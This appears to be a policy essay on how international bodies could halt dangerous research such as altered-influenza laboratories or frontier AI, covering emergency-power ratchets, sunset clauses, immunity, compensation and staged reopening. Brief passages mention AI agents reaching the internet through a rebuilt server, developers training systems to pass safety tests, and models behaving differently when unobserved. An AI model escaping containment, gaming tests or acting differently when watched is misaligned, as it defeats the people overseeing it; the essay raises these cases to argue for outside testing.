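In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues that international organisations often grow through "authority leaps", sudden expansions that they justify by the needs of a crisis. These leaps happen in the open, and the most powerful members usually support or at least allow them. Other scholars had mostly studied mission creep, in which officials stretch their mandate so slowly that members hardly notice. Governments might accept a power to halt research because they expect officials to use it rarely and hand it back afterwards, but Kreuder-Sonnen doubts that emergency powers usually work this way.

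Emergency powers can grow in a leap, when an organisation takes over work that belongs to someone else and overrides the rights of those it governs. The UN Security Council did both less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its Resolution 1373 ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' money and tighten border controls. Some of these rules came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. Until then the Council had dealt with particular conflicts, but now it was in effect passing laws for the whole world. Colombia was on the Council at the time, and its deputy ambassador later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

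### Ratchets and rollbacks

Kreuder-Sonnen's book on emergency powers compares six leaps in authority. He calls the result a ratchet when the new power becomes permanent and a rollback when opponents cut it back.

| Organisation and crisis | New power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, after September 2001 | Making general laws for all states | Ratchet: the Council used it again in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
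| Security Council, after September 2001 | Blacklisting terrorism suspects | Rollback: the Council accepted limits |
| WHO, SARS in 2003 | Issuing warnings without the affected state's consent | Ratchet: members put it in the 2005 regulations |
| WHO, swine flu in 2009 | Raising pandemic alerts on secret advice | Rollback: members demanded openness |
| European Union, euro crisis from 2010 | Lending to governments on condition that they cut spending and change their laws | Mostly a ratchet: the bailout fund is permanent |
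| European Central Bank, euro crisis | Acting as lender of last resort to governments | Ratchet: the EU's judges upheld it |

Powerful states can block attempts to repeal a power that suits them, and each use of the power creates a precedent for the next. Officials often hold the only evidence about whether the danger has passed, and judges hesitate to overrule them in a crisis. But these advantages do not explain why some powers were rolled back. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both of the Security Council's new powers, but only the lawmaking power survived intact.

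In E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on which side is more convincing about whether the power is proportionate. When states debated the lawmaking power in 2004, fear of terrorism was high and the power restricted governments, not individuals. The blacklists punished named people without a hearing, and the dispute over them peaked between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded.

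The evidence that argument made the difference is weak. The theory uses three factors to explain six outcomes, and it is fairly easy to make that many factors fit so few cases. The factors are how serious the crisis seemed, how well the measures worked and how far they intruded on people's rights. Governments' public speeches also don't show what changed their minds. In the blacklist case, European judges also struck down the rules that applied the sanctions in the EU, so the Council had a practical problem as well as a weak argument.

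In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Monika Heupel makes a related criticism, that the focus on rhetoric neglects quieter ways of making a new power seem normal. After the Security Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction, the committee overseeing it worked with respected organisations in the field and copied reporting routines from treaties. It invited academics to take part in its reviews and put non-governmental organisations in touch with states that needed help, which gave some early critics a reason to support it. The Council did not punish states that ignored their duties. Heupel also warns against overstating the ratchet, since the Council has made general laws of this kind on only three subjects.

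An order to close a laboratory would resemble the blacklists more than the lawmaking, because it would affect a named company and its staff. If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, this would make the power easier to cut back, provided the company could take its case to a court and the public.

### The emergency trap

Having the power to declare emergencies may also encourage officials to find them. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, call this the "emergency trap". Once the power exists, officials can more easily treat a problem as a grave threat. They also have more reason to do so, because a declaration increases their authority and people expect them to act.

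One example is swine flu. Until early May 2009, the WHO's website said that a pandemic would cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed this wording without public discussion, and in June it declared a pandemic. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared one, and the declaration directly activated eleven of these contracts. The WHO's later review criticised how it had handled the change, but concluded that the new wording matched what it had always meant by a pandemic.

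The WHO's record since then does not fit the theory well. It declared only eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and over Ebola in 2014, fear of angering governments seems to have held it back more than the trap pushed it to act. The WHO needs governments' goodwill for its other work. A body that existed only to halt dangerous research might be more vulnerable to the trap, because it would have to use that power now and then to show that it was needed.

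Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest letting one body declare the emergency and another choose the measures. At the WHO, the Director-General does both. The Roman Republic had a similar safeguard, which the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman describes in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). In a crisis the Senate could ask the two consuls, the chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed past the limit. When Sulla and Julius Caesar revived the office in the first century BC, they ignored the time limit, and nobody was strong enough to enforce it.

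For the influenza laboratory, a scientific panel could decide whether there was an emergency and the national regulator could decide what had to stop, so the panel would gain no power over the company by declaring an emergency. Dividing the decisions would add some delay, perhaps a day, and would achieve little if the same governments controlled both bodies.

### Evidence from national emergencies

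About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, so there is much more evidence about governments' emergency powers than about those of international organisations. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) finds that more people die in disasters in countries whose constitutions give the government greater emergency powers.

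Their original analysis used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each covering a year in which the country had a significant natural disaster. They scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and what powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They controlled for the number of people each disaster affected, national income, the form of government and other differences. Deaths were higher where declaring an emergency gave the government more power, and this association came mainly from the power to suspend rights. In the more serious disasters, governments that stood to gain more power also violated basic rights more often. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths.

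This does not prove that the powers caused deaths. If using them did the harm, we would expect the link to be stronger when the government had declared an emergency, but it was not. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also be worse at enforcing building codes or organising rescues.

The two economists' other work supports the emergency trap more directly. Between 1985 and 2014, governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters where the constitution made this easy, but not after political turmoil. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 per cent, unlawful. For emergencies that began with domestic events, unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency, which is surprising because a longer list should make it easier to find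 a lawful reason. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found, in a working paper, that countries very rarely drop emergency provisions once they adopt them.

An international body has no police force and cannot censor a newspaper, so these results apply to it only loosely. But they suggest that a treaty should restrict what officials gain from an emergency as well as how they declare one. A body that could stop an experiment but not seize its data, take over the company running it or collect fines for its own budget would have less to gain from a false alarm.

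### Who gains when a rival closes

Competitors could gain from a closure even if the officials did not. The leading AI developers are only months apart, so a six-month closure could give the lead to a competitor. Vaccine companies also race each other. A rival's government that called for a closure might sincerely believe the work was dangerous, but nobody could easily tell whether it was acting from fear or self-interest.

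An international halt power would probably harm powerful states least. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that the United States largely drafted Resolution 1373 and modelled it on its own laws, so it had almost nothing to change. The harm was greatest in smaller developing countries, where some governments used the new rules to suppress their opponents. The same could happen with a halt power if one large state wrote safety standards that its own laboratories already met.

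A treaty could bar states with a competing project from voting on a closure. This rule would work for the influenza laboratory, since most countries have no stake in its research, but it would work badly for the most advanced AI, because the United States and China are the main competitors and also have much of the expertise needed to judge the danger.

The meaning of "dangerous research" could widen too. The Security Council first used its lawmaking power against terrorism in general, then extended it to weapons of mass destruction and to people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. A body that began with authority over research on altered influenza viruses might extend it to ordinary vaccine work with the same viruses. MIRI's draft AI treaty would already cover some published research as well as large training runs.

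A fixed list of covered work would prevent this, but it could also leave out the next danger. The WHO's old list of diseases, for example, did not cover SARS when it appeared. A reasonable compromise would be a short list to which officials could add a new kind of work for 30 days, after which the addition would lapse unless a large majority of members approved it. The study of unlawful emergencies also supports keeping the list short, although it cannot show that long lists cause abuse.

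Secrecy would make misuse harder to detect. The file on a closure might contain trade secrets or instructions for making a virus more contagious, so officials would often have a good reason not to publish it. They could use the same reason to hide weak evidence or a favour to a competitor. After American agents secretly used UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq, few governments would simply trust such an organisation to be honest.

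For national emergencies, Ackerman proposes giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the government. In an international version, states that voted against a closure could hold most of the seats on a small committee that reads the whole file. These states would look hard for mistakes, but they might also leak the company's secrets, so the committee should work in a secure room and take no copies away.

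### What happens without a legal power

Governments might prefer not to create a power that can be abused in so many ways. Ackerman takes this objection seriously and sums it up as "If you build it, they will come", meaning that officials who have emergency powers will use them for moderate crises. He replies that serious crises will come anyway, and that officials who lack a suitable law will stretch one that doesn't fit.

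Emergency action tends to be informal and secretive when an organisation has no rules for it, as Kreuder-Sonnen notes in E-International Relations. Nobody has set an end date or a right of appeal. The WHO improvised with its SARS warnings, as the US government did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. Many AI laws leave a similar gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty AI laws and other instruments, found that Utah's AI Policy Act and the chatbot laws of twelve American states contain no power to halt anything.

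The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have argued that officials in a true emergency may do better to break the law openly and then ask the public to approve what they did. That way, an extreme measure would not become a legal precedent. Ackerman objects that once officials treat lawbreaking as a virtue, they may stir up panic so they can continue. The SARS case also counts against the proposal, because governments agreed in 2005 to make the WHO's improvised powers permanent.

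Written limits can also fail. Markus Patberg, a political theorist writing in the same collection as Heupel, fears that an emergency constitution for the EU could be ineffective because judges rarely dare to block a measure during a crisis. Still, the case for a written power is probably stronger for research than for most emergencies. An international body could not enforce an improvised closure, so a powerful state would improvise instead, using its own export laws, sanctions or aircraft, and a foreign company would have even less protection against those.

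### Sunset clauses and rising majorities

A sunset clause is the most familiar way to stop an emergency from becoming permanent, but it often fails because renewal is too easy. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls this the "exit problem": constitutions specify in detail who may declare an emergency but include very little about how it must end. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Its law limits each declaration to one year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority. The emergency that US President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later because each of his successors had renewed it annually.

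The WHO has had the same problem with polio. It declared an international emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations every three months in late 2025. It had a real reason to continue, because the virus was still spreading, but after eleven years the emergency was hard to distinguish from an ordinary programme.

A sunset clause works better when only someone outside the executive can extend the measure. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, wants the president's emergency declarations to lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, with a new vote every year. These votes force a debate, but the same majority can extend the emergency each time.

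Ackerman proposes that extending emergency powers should require larger and larger majorities in the legislature. He designed the plan for detaining suspects after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. A further two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, another two months 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

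The table applies this to a council with 15 members. Its last two columns show the chance that the council would renew a closure when the danger was real, assuming that members judge independently. In one column, each member recognises the danger 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier voting example, and in the other, 90 per cent.

| Extension | Share needed | Votes of 15 | Members who can block it | Renewal if each is right 70% of the time | Renewal if each is right 90% of the time |
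|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Over 50% | 8 | 8 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Second | 60% | 9 | 7 | 87% | Over 99% |
| Third | 70% | 11 | 5 | 52% | 99% |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 12 | 4 | 30% | 94% |

Suppose six members wanted the influenza laboratory closed because it competed with their own companies. They would need two more votes for the first extension but six more, or two-thirds of the neutral members, for the fourth. This strongly protects against a closure being prolonged for political reasons.

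The drawback of rising majorities is that four council members friendly to the host government could end a justified closure after about six months. Unlike the fear that follows a terrorist attack, which usually fades, a fault such as a broken exhaust filter lasts until someone repairs it. At the fourth vote, the council would lift a necessary closure 70 per cent of the time if members knew no more than they did on the first day, but only about 6 per cent of the time if inspections had raised each member's accuracy to 90 per cent. Rising majorities are therefore safe only if inspectors can enter the building during the closure and every member sees their findings. If the company still has not fixed the fault after six months, the national regulator should deal with it under ordinary licensing law, which allows a permanent refusal and gives the company its usual right of appeal.

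### Why "until it is safe" is a weak end condition

Setting an end date or requiring a vote does not settle what must change before work can resume. An order closing a single laboratory can name a test that its filter must pass. For AI, drafters are tempted to write that a halt will last until development is safe, and MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body continue a pause on roughly that basis.

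In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke looked for better wording in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them listed conditions under which the treaty would end because its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

A condition for ending emergency powers is seldom both accurate and easy to verify. "AI is safe" describes what people want, but governments worry about different dangers, such as AI systems beyond human control, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment, and might never agree that all of them had passed. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger. Tests fall between the two. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them made it produce harmful output in all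 ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Interested parties would also try to influence whether the halt ends. A developer could train its system to pass the required test without making it safer in other ways. If the halt was to end after a year without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could stage an incident. If the condition was vague, any government that benefited from the halt could prolong it just by saying that the condition had not yet been met.

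Finke recommends limiting the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the rules. If governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. They could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up.

This is much better than an open-ended halt, but a state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. If the agreement continued by default, a state that gained from the limits could stall in the same way. Which risk drafters accept should depend on how many people the halt affects and how easily governments could impose it again. An emergency order against one company should end by default, because officials can issue a new one within days if they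 have fresh evidence. A worldwide limit that took years to negotiate would be much harder to restore, so the case for letting it continue while governments argue over the conditions is stronger.

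## Who answers for a wrongful shutdown, and how work restarts

A shutdown order that should not have been issued does harm even if it ends on time. Suppose an international team closes the influenza laboratory for a month, tests the exhaust filter and finds that it worked all along. The company has lost about $20 million and wants it back. It also wants someone in authority to say publicly that its laboratory was safe.

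### Why the company can't simply sue

A national court would almost certainly dismiss a lawsuit against an international body over a wrongful shutdown. A 1946 convention gives the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it, and the WHO's constitution grants the WHO whatever immunity its work requires. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal conclude that immunity has blocked every attempt to hold such organisations responsible in national courts. UN officials are also immune for what they do in their jobs, although the Secretary-General should waive their immunity if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the UN.

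There are good reasons for immunity. Without it, an organisation with nearly 200 members would be subject to the courts of every member, and some of those courts do what their governments want. A judge in the laboratory's own country could cancel a closure on the day it began, and a hostile government could obstruct the organisation with repeated lawsuits. A body that closes laboratories would face far more of these suits than one that only gives advice.

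An organisation that is immune from lawsuits can still owe compensation for harm it causes. The International Court of Justice explained this in a 1999 advisory opinion about Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert whom several companies had sued for defamation in Malaysia. The court held that Malaysia had to respect his immunity, but added that the UN may have to pay for harm its agents cause, and that such claims should go through the UN's own settlement procedures.

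The company would have a better chance against whoever carried out the order than against the international body. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of men whom Dutch UN peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, although the UN remained immune. If a national regulator signs the halt order, the company can appeal as usual and might get the order cancelled. Compensation would be much harder to get, and the judge might never see the international body's evidence.

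### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake devastated Haiti, cholera broke out there for the first time in at least a century. UN peacekeepers from Nepal had recently arrived at a base near Mirebalais, and sewage from the base had leaked into a tributary of the country's longest river. Genetic tests later matched the Haitian bacteria to a strain from Nepal. The epidemic infected about 800,000 people and killed nearly 10,000.

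The convention that makes the UN immune also requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private claims against it. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In November 2011, lawyers sent the UN claims on behalf of about 5,000 victims. Fifteen months later, the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

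The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity after breaking its promise to offer another way to settle claims. In August 2016 a US appeals court rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations*. The judges held that the convention does not make immunity conditional on that promise, and that the case could proceed only if the UN expressly waived its immunity. No court decided whether the UN had been negligent.

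Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the organisation's legal position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". In December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's role and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims, without accepting legal liability. The plan relied on voluntary donations, and in 2020 a group of UN human rights experts complained that it had raised only about 5 per cent of the money.

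A treaty on emergency shutdowns could easily repeat this failure if it promised a settlement procedure but left officials to create it after something went wrong. To prevent that, members would need to appoint the judges and pay into a compensation fund before the body issued its first shutdown order.

### A small opening in American law

Fishing communities and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat persuaded the US Supreme Court to narrow the immunity of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies. The corporation had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station near their homes. The residents said the plant had polluted their air and water, and that the corporation had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions.

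*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* depended on an American law of 1945 that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost absolute in 1945, but foreign governments have since lost it for most commercial activities. The corporation argued that international organisations still had the 1945 level of immunity. In February 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one and held that they have only the immunity foreign governments have today.

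Lower courts still dismissed the villagers' case again in 2020 and 2021, because the conduct central to it had taken place in India and the exception covers only commercial activity with a close enough link to the United States. The ruling would help the influenza company even less, because ordering a laboratory to close is regulation, not commerce. The founders of a shutdown body could also give it broader immunity by treaty, as the UN's members did.

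### Punishment without a hearing

The UN Security Council's sanctions list for terrorism suspects, which grew out of a 1999 resolution, is the best-documented case of an international power that began with no remedy for mistakes and later acquired a partial one. UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011) explains that every UN member must freeze the assets of the people and organisations on the list, bar the people from travelling and stop anyone supplying them with weapons. At first, a committee of the Council's members could add a name based on secret intelligence, and the person had no hearing and nobody independent to appeal to. According to E-International Relations, one critic compared the system to *The Trial*, Franz Kafka's novel about a man whose accusers never tell him the charge. The comparison appears in a 2009 Canadian court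 ruling.

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001. He could not sue the UN, so he challenged the European regulation that froze his assets in the EU. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. The judges accepted that the authorities could freeze his money without warning, since a warning would have let him move it. But they held that he should have received the reasons soon afterwards, so that he could defend himself in court. They kept the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

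The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again. In July 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. It held that when someone disputes the allegations, he does not have to prove his innocence, and the authorities must produce evidence for at least one reason that is strong enough to justify the sanctions. The EU had produced no such evidence against Kadi. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

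Kadi's removal followed a review by the Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post the Security Council created in December 2009. The office began work in July 2010 with an eighteen-month mandate (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2011). The Council has kept renewing the mandate, most recently until June 2027 (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024).

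The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the listed person and recommends whether the committee should remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member opposes it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Before then, a single objection could keep a person on the list.

By March 2025 the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had completed the process. The committee granted 72 of them and refused 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list. The 69 per cent success rate is not the share of all names listed by mistake, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply, and some petitioners may have supported terrorism years ago and since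 stopped. Still, without a way to request a review, most of the people removed would probably have stayed on the list much longer.

### What the Ombudsperson cannot do

The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to hand over its evidence. In two cases that ended in 2024, seven states did not reply to requests for information, according to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The office had 22 arrangements for seeing classified material, though the UN has 193 members. It also suspected that it received few petitions because many people on the list did not know they could apply.

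The process is also slow. In one successful case, the committee received the petition on 28 December 2023 and removed the name on 21 February 2025, almost fourteen months later. A laboratory losing $20 million a month would lose about $280 million in that time. The Ombudsperson cannot lift sanctions during a review or award compensation afterwards.

Money problems have weakened the office. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, had to postpone one interview because the UN could not pay for the trip, and slow translations delayed other decisions. He worked as a consultant on a contract that depended on the UN approving its budget. In March 2025 he announced that he would resign that October. An expert's report for the United Nations noted frequent criticism that the sanctions system lacks independent judicial review, which an official in Malanjum's position can hardly provide.

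The committee's periodic reviews have sometimes missed obvious problems. Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, an al-Qaeda courier, reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) shows that the committee reviewed his entry in 2021 but removed it only in May 2026. There can be a reason to keep a dead person's assets frozen, for instance if the heirs might give them to a terrorist group. But a name can evidently stay on the list for years after a scheduled review when no one outside the committee presses for its removal.

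### An organisation that accepts liability

The International Seabed Authority, which can issue emergency orders to mining companies, has a better arrangement. The Authority is immune from lawsuits in national courts, but Article 22 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes it liable for damage from wrongful acts in using its powers. A company can claim its actual loss before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, but it receives less if its own conduct contributed to the damage.

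The article also counts leaks of industrial secrets by the Authority's staff as wrongful acts. Another part of the convention forbids staff to disclose these secrets, even after they leave the Authority.

This arrangement keeps the benefits of immunity while still letting the company claim damages. One specialised court hears every claim, so the Authority does not have to defend itself in dozens of countries. No company appears to have won damages under Article 22, so nobody knows how much the judges would award.

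If compensation were limited to "wrongful" shutdowns, the influenza company would get nothing when officials had followed every rule and acted on good evidence that turned out to be misleading, because those officials would have done nothing wrong. Many closures would be false alarms of this kind, so the limit would leave a large gap in compensation.

### A review within days

A shutdown treaty could combine the Seabed Authority's court with the protections that Kadi won. The deadlines below are only a suggestion.

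| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| With the order | The body names the suspected fault, summarises its evidence and says which tests would end the halt |
| Within 3 days | A judge hears both sides and reads the whole file, while the order stays in force |
| Within 14 days | The judge confirms, narrows or cancels the order and gives written reasons |
| Within 6 months of reopening | A common fund pays the company's proven losses |

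The judge would need help from an engineer who works for neither side, since much of the argument would be about air-pressure readings. Judges should also serve a single long term on a guaranteed salary, and the body whose orders they review should have no say over that salary.

Secret evidence is harder to handle. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that judges must be able to see the evidence even when security reasons keep it from the person concerned. If the authorities withhold it from the judges, the court must decide without it. Britain adds a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and challenges it on the person's behalf but generally cannot discuss it with them. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that suspects under certain terrorism restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to answer them.

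These rules could make an intelligence service withhold a true warning for fear of exposing its source. A treaty could therefore let the body order a two-day pause on evidence it has not yet shown to anyone outside. To extend the pause, the body would have to show the judge that evidence or rely on what its inspectors found in the building.

The company's secrets also need protection during these proceedings. Inspectors should record only what bears on the fault, and the judge should hear evidence about trade secrets in private. The court should also log everyone who opens the file, because if a competitor later obtained the company's design for a vaccine, the company would find it very hard to prove who had leaked it. The treaty could require the court to presume that the leak came from the international body if the log was missing or incomplete.

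### Would paying for mistakes make officials too cautious?

Officials who fear a large bill may wait too long to order a shutdown. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a man who ran bungee jumps from a crane had lost business after a safety inspector insisted on certification he did not need. The English Court of Appeal refused to let him sue for negligence, partly because the threat of such claims could make inspectors unduly cautious. The judges relied on common sense rather than data about how inspectors behave, but the concern is plausible. At Davis-Besse, the US nuclear regulator's own watchdog thought the cost to the company had delayed a shutdown, even though the regulator would not have had to pay it.

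The danger of inaction is greatest if the international body pays for false alarms from its own budget. It would then have a financial reason to do nothing, because it would lose money each time it closed a safe laboratory but would probably pay nothing if it ignored a dangerous one. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal find that the law on an organisation's responsibility for failing to use its emergency powers is much less developed than the law on misusing them.

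If nobody compensates the company for a closure, the officials who order it can ignore the expense, and the company bears the whole cost of protecting everybody else. Governments already pay this kind of compensation in farming. Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion for animals it slaughtered in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, including many that were healthy. In bird flu outbreaks, it pays for healthy birds that officials cull but not for birds that have already fallen ill, so a farmer who reports early gets more.

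A common fund could work the same way, with fees from all covered laboratories and contributions from governments. Suppose the body received 50 serious alarms a year and only one was real. If it answered each with a two-day pause costing $1 million, compensation for the 49 false alarms would total $49 million, or $49,000 for each of 1,000 laboratories. If it answered each with a month-long closure instead, the total would be $980 million, or $980,000 per laboratory. The fund is therefore affordable only if the body starts with short pauses.

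The fund should pay for honest mistakes regardless of fault, and payment should not count as an admission. Officials would be personally liable only if they acted in bad faith. A company that had hidden records or turned inspectors away would get less, as under the seabed rules. Covering only perhaps 80 or 90 per cent of losses would also leave companies some reason to keep good maintenance records, which are the easiest way to end a false alarm.

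To balance the pressure on officials, independent reviewers should examine serious warnings that did not lead to a halt, and publish their findings. They could not compensate victims of an outbreak, whose losses could exceed any fund, but officials would know that someone would review their decisions not to act.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should shift as evidence comes in. At first it should fall on the international body, which has made an accusation by ordering the shutdown. If its inspectors find nothing wrong within the time allowed, the halt should end without the company having to prove that its laboratory is safe, because it is nearly impossible to prove that a building has no faults.

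If the inspectors find a broken filter, the company should have to show that it has fixed the filter, because it knows the building best and can choose the repair. To reopen, it should have to meet only the conditions in the shutdown order. Officials could add a condition if they discovered another serious fault, but they would have to justify it to the judge as they did the original order. Otherwise they could keep a laboratory closed by raising new questions.

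Someone other than the repair team should check the repairs before research restarts. OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after rebuilding a compromised server, and its agents soon reached the internet through the rebuilt server. An outside team might have found the same route if it had tried to break out of the new system before the tests resumed.

### Reopening in stages

Staged reopening lets a laboratory recover some of its work early, as Fort Detrick did, while limiting the damage if the repair fails. The influenza laboratory could proceed as follows:

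1. Test the new filter, the air pressure and the backup power with no live virus in use.
2. Resume work with harmless or well-understood microbes and watch for faults.
3. Resume experiments with ordinary influenza viruses.
4. Resume the experiments with altered bird flu in animals.

Each stage of the restart should have a test and a deadline for the inspectors' answer. If they miss the deadline, the company should be able to go straight to the judge. Letting the company move to the next stage automatically would be risky, since the inspectors may be late because they have found a problem.

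It makes sense to judge the evidence by the threshold that justified the halt, which was 0.4 per cent for a month's closure of the influenza laboratory. Suppose the chance of an outbreak was 2 per cent when the alarm came in, and that a filter test catches 80 per cent of dangerous faults and always passes a sound filter. After one pass, the chance that danger remains is

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.41 per cent.

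This is still slightly above the threshold. If the laboratory also passed a second test of the same quality, using a different method so that it would not miss the same faults, the chance would fall to about 0.08 per cent and the laboratory could reopen. In a real case the figures would be guesses, but the calculation shows why one clean result may not be enough.

A quiet period after the repair is much weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose the inspectors want 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a leak is below 1 in 1,000 a day. They would need n days without a leak, where

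0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives nearly 3,000 days, or more than eight years. No laboratory could wait that long, so the inspectors have to test the parts directly, for instance by cutting the power deliberately to see whether the backup fans start. For an AI system, they would have to attack its containment and look for behaviour that appears only when the system does not seem to recognise a test. This is harder than checking a fan, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere.

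Fixing the filter would not settle whether anyone should make bird flu more contagious, a question scientists and governments have struggled with for years. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding similar experiments while it wrote new rules, which took until December 2017. Its health research agency let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue in the meantime. Once a company's repaired laboratory has passed its tests, an emergency order should not keep it closed until that kind of debate ends. If a government thinks the experiment itself is unacceptable, it should refuse or withdraw the licence under ordinary law, where the company can defend the research as well as the filter.
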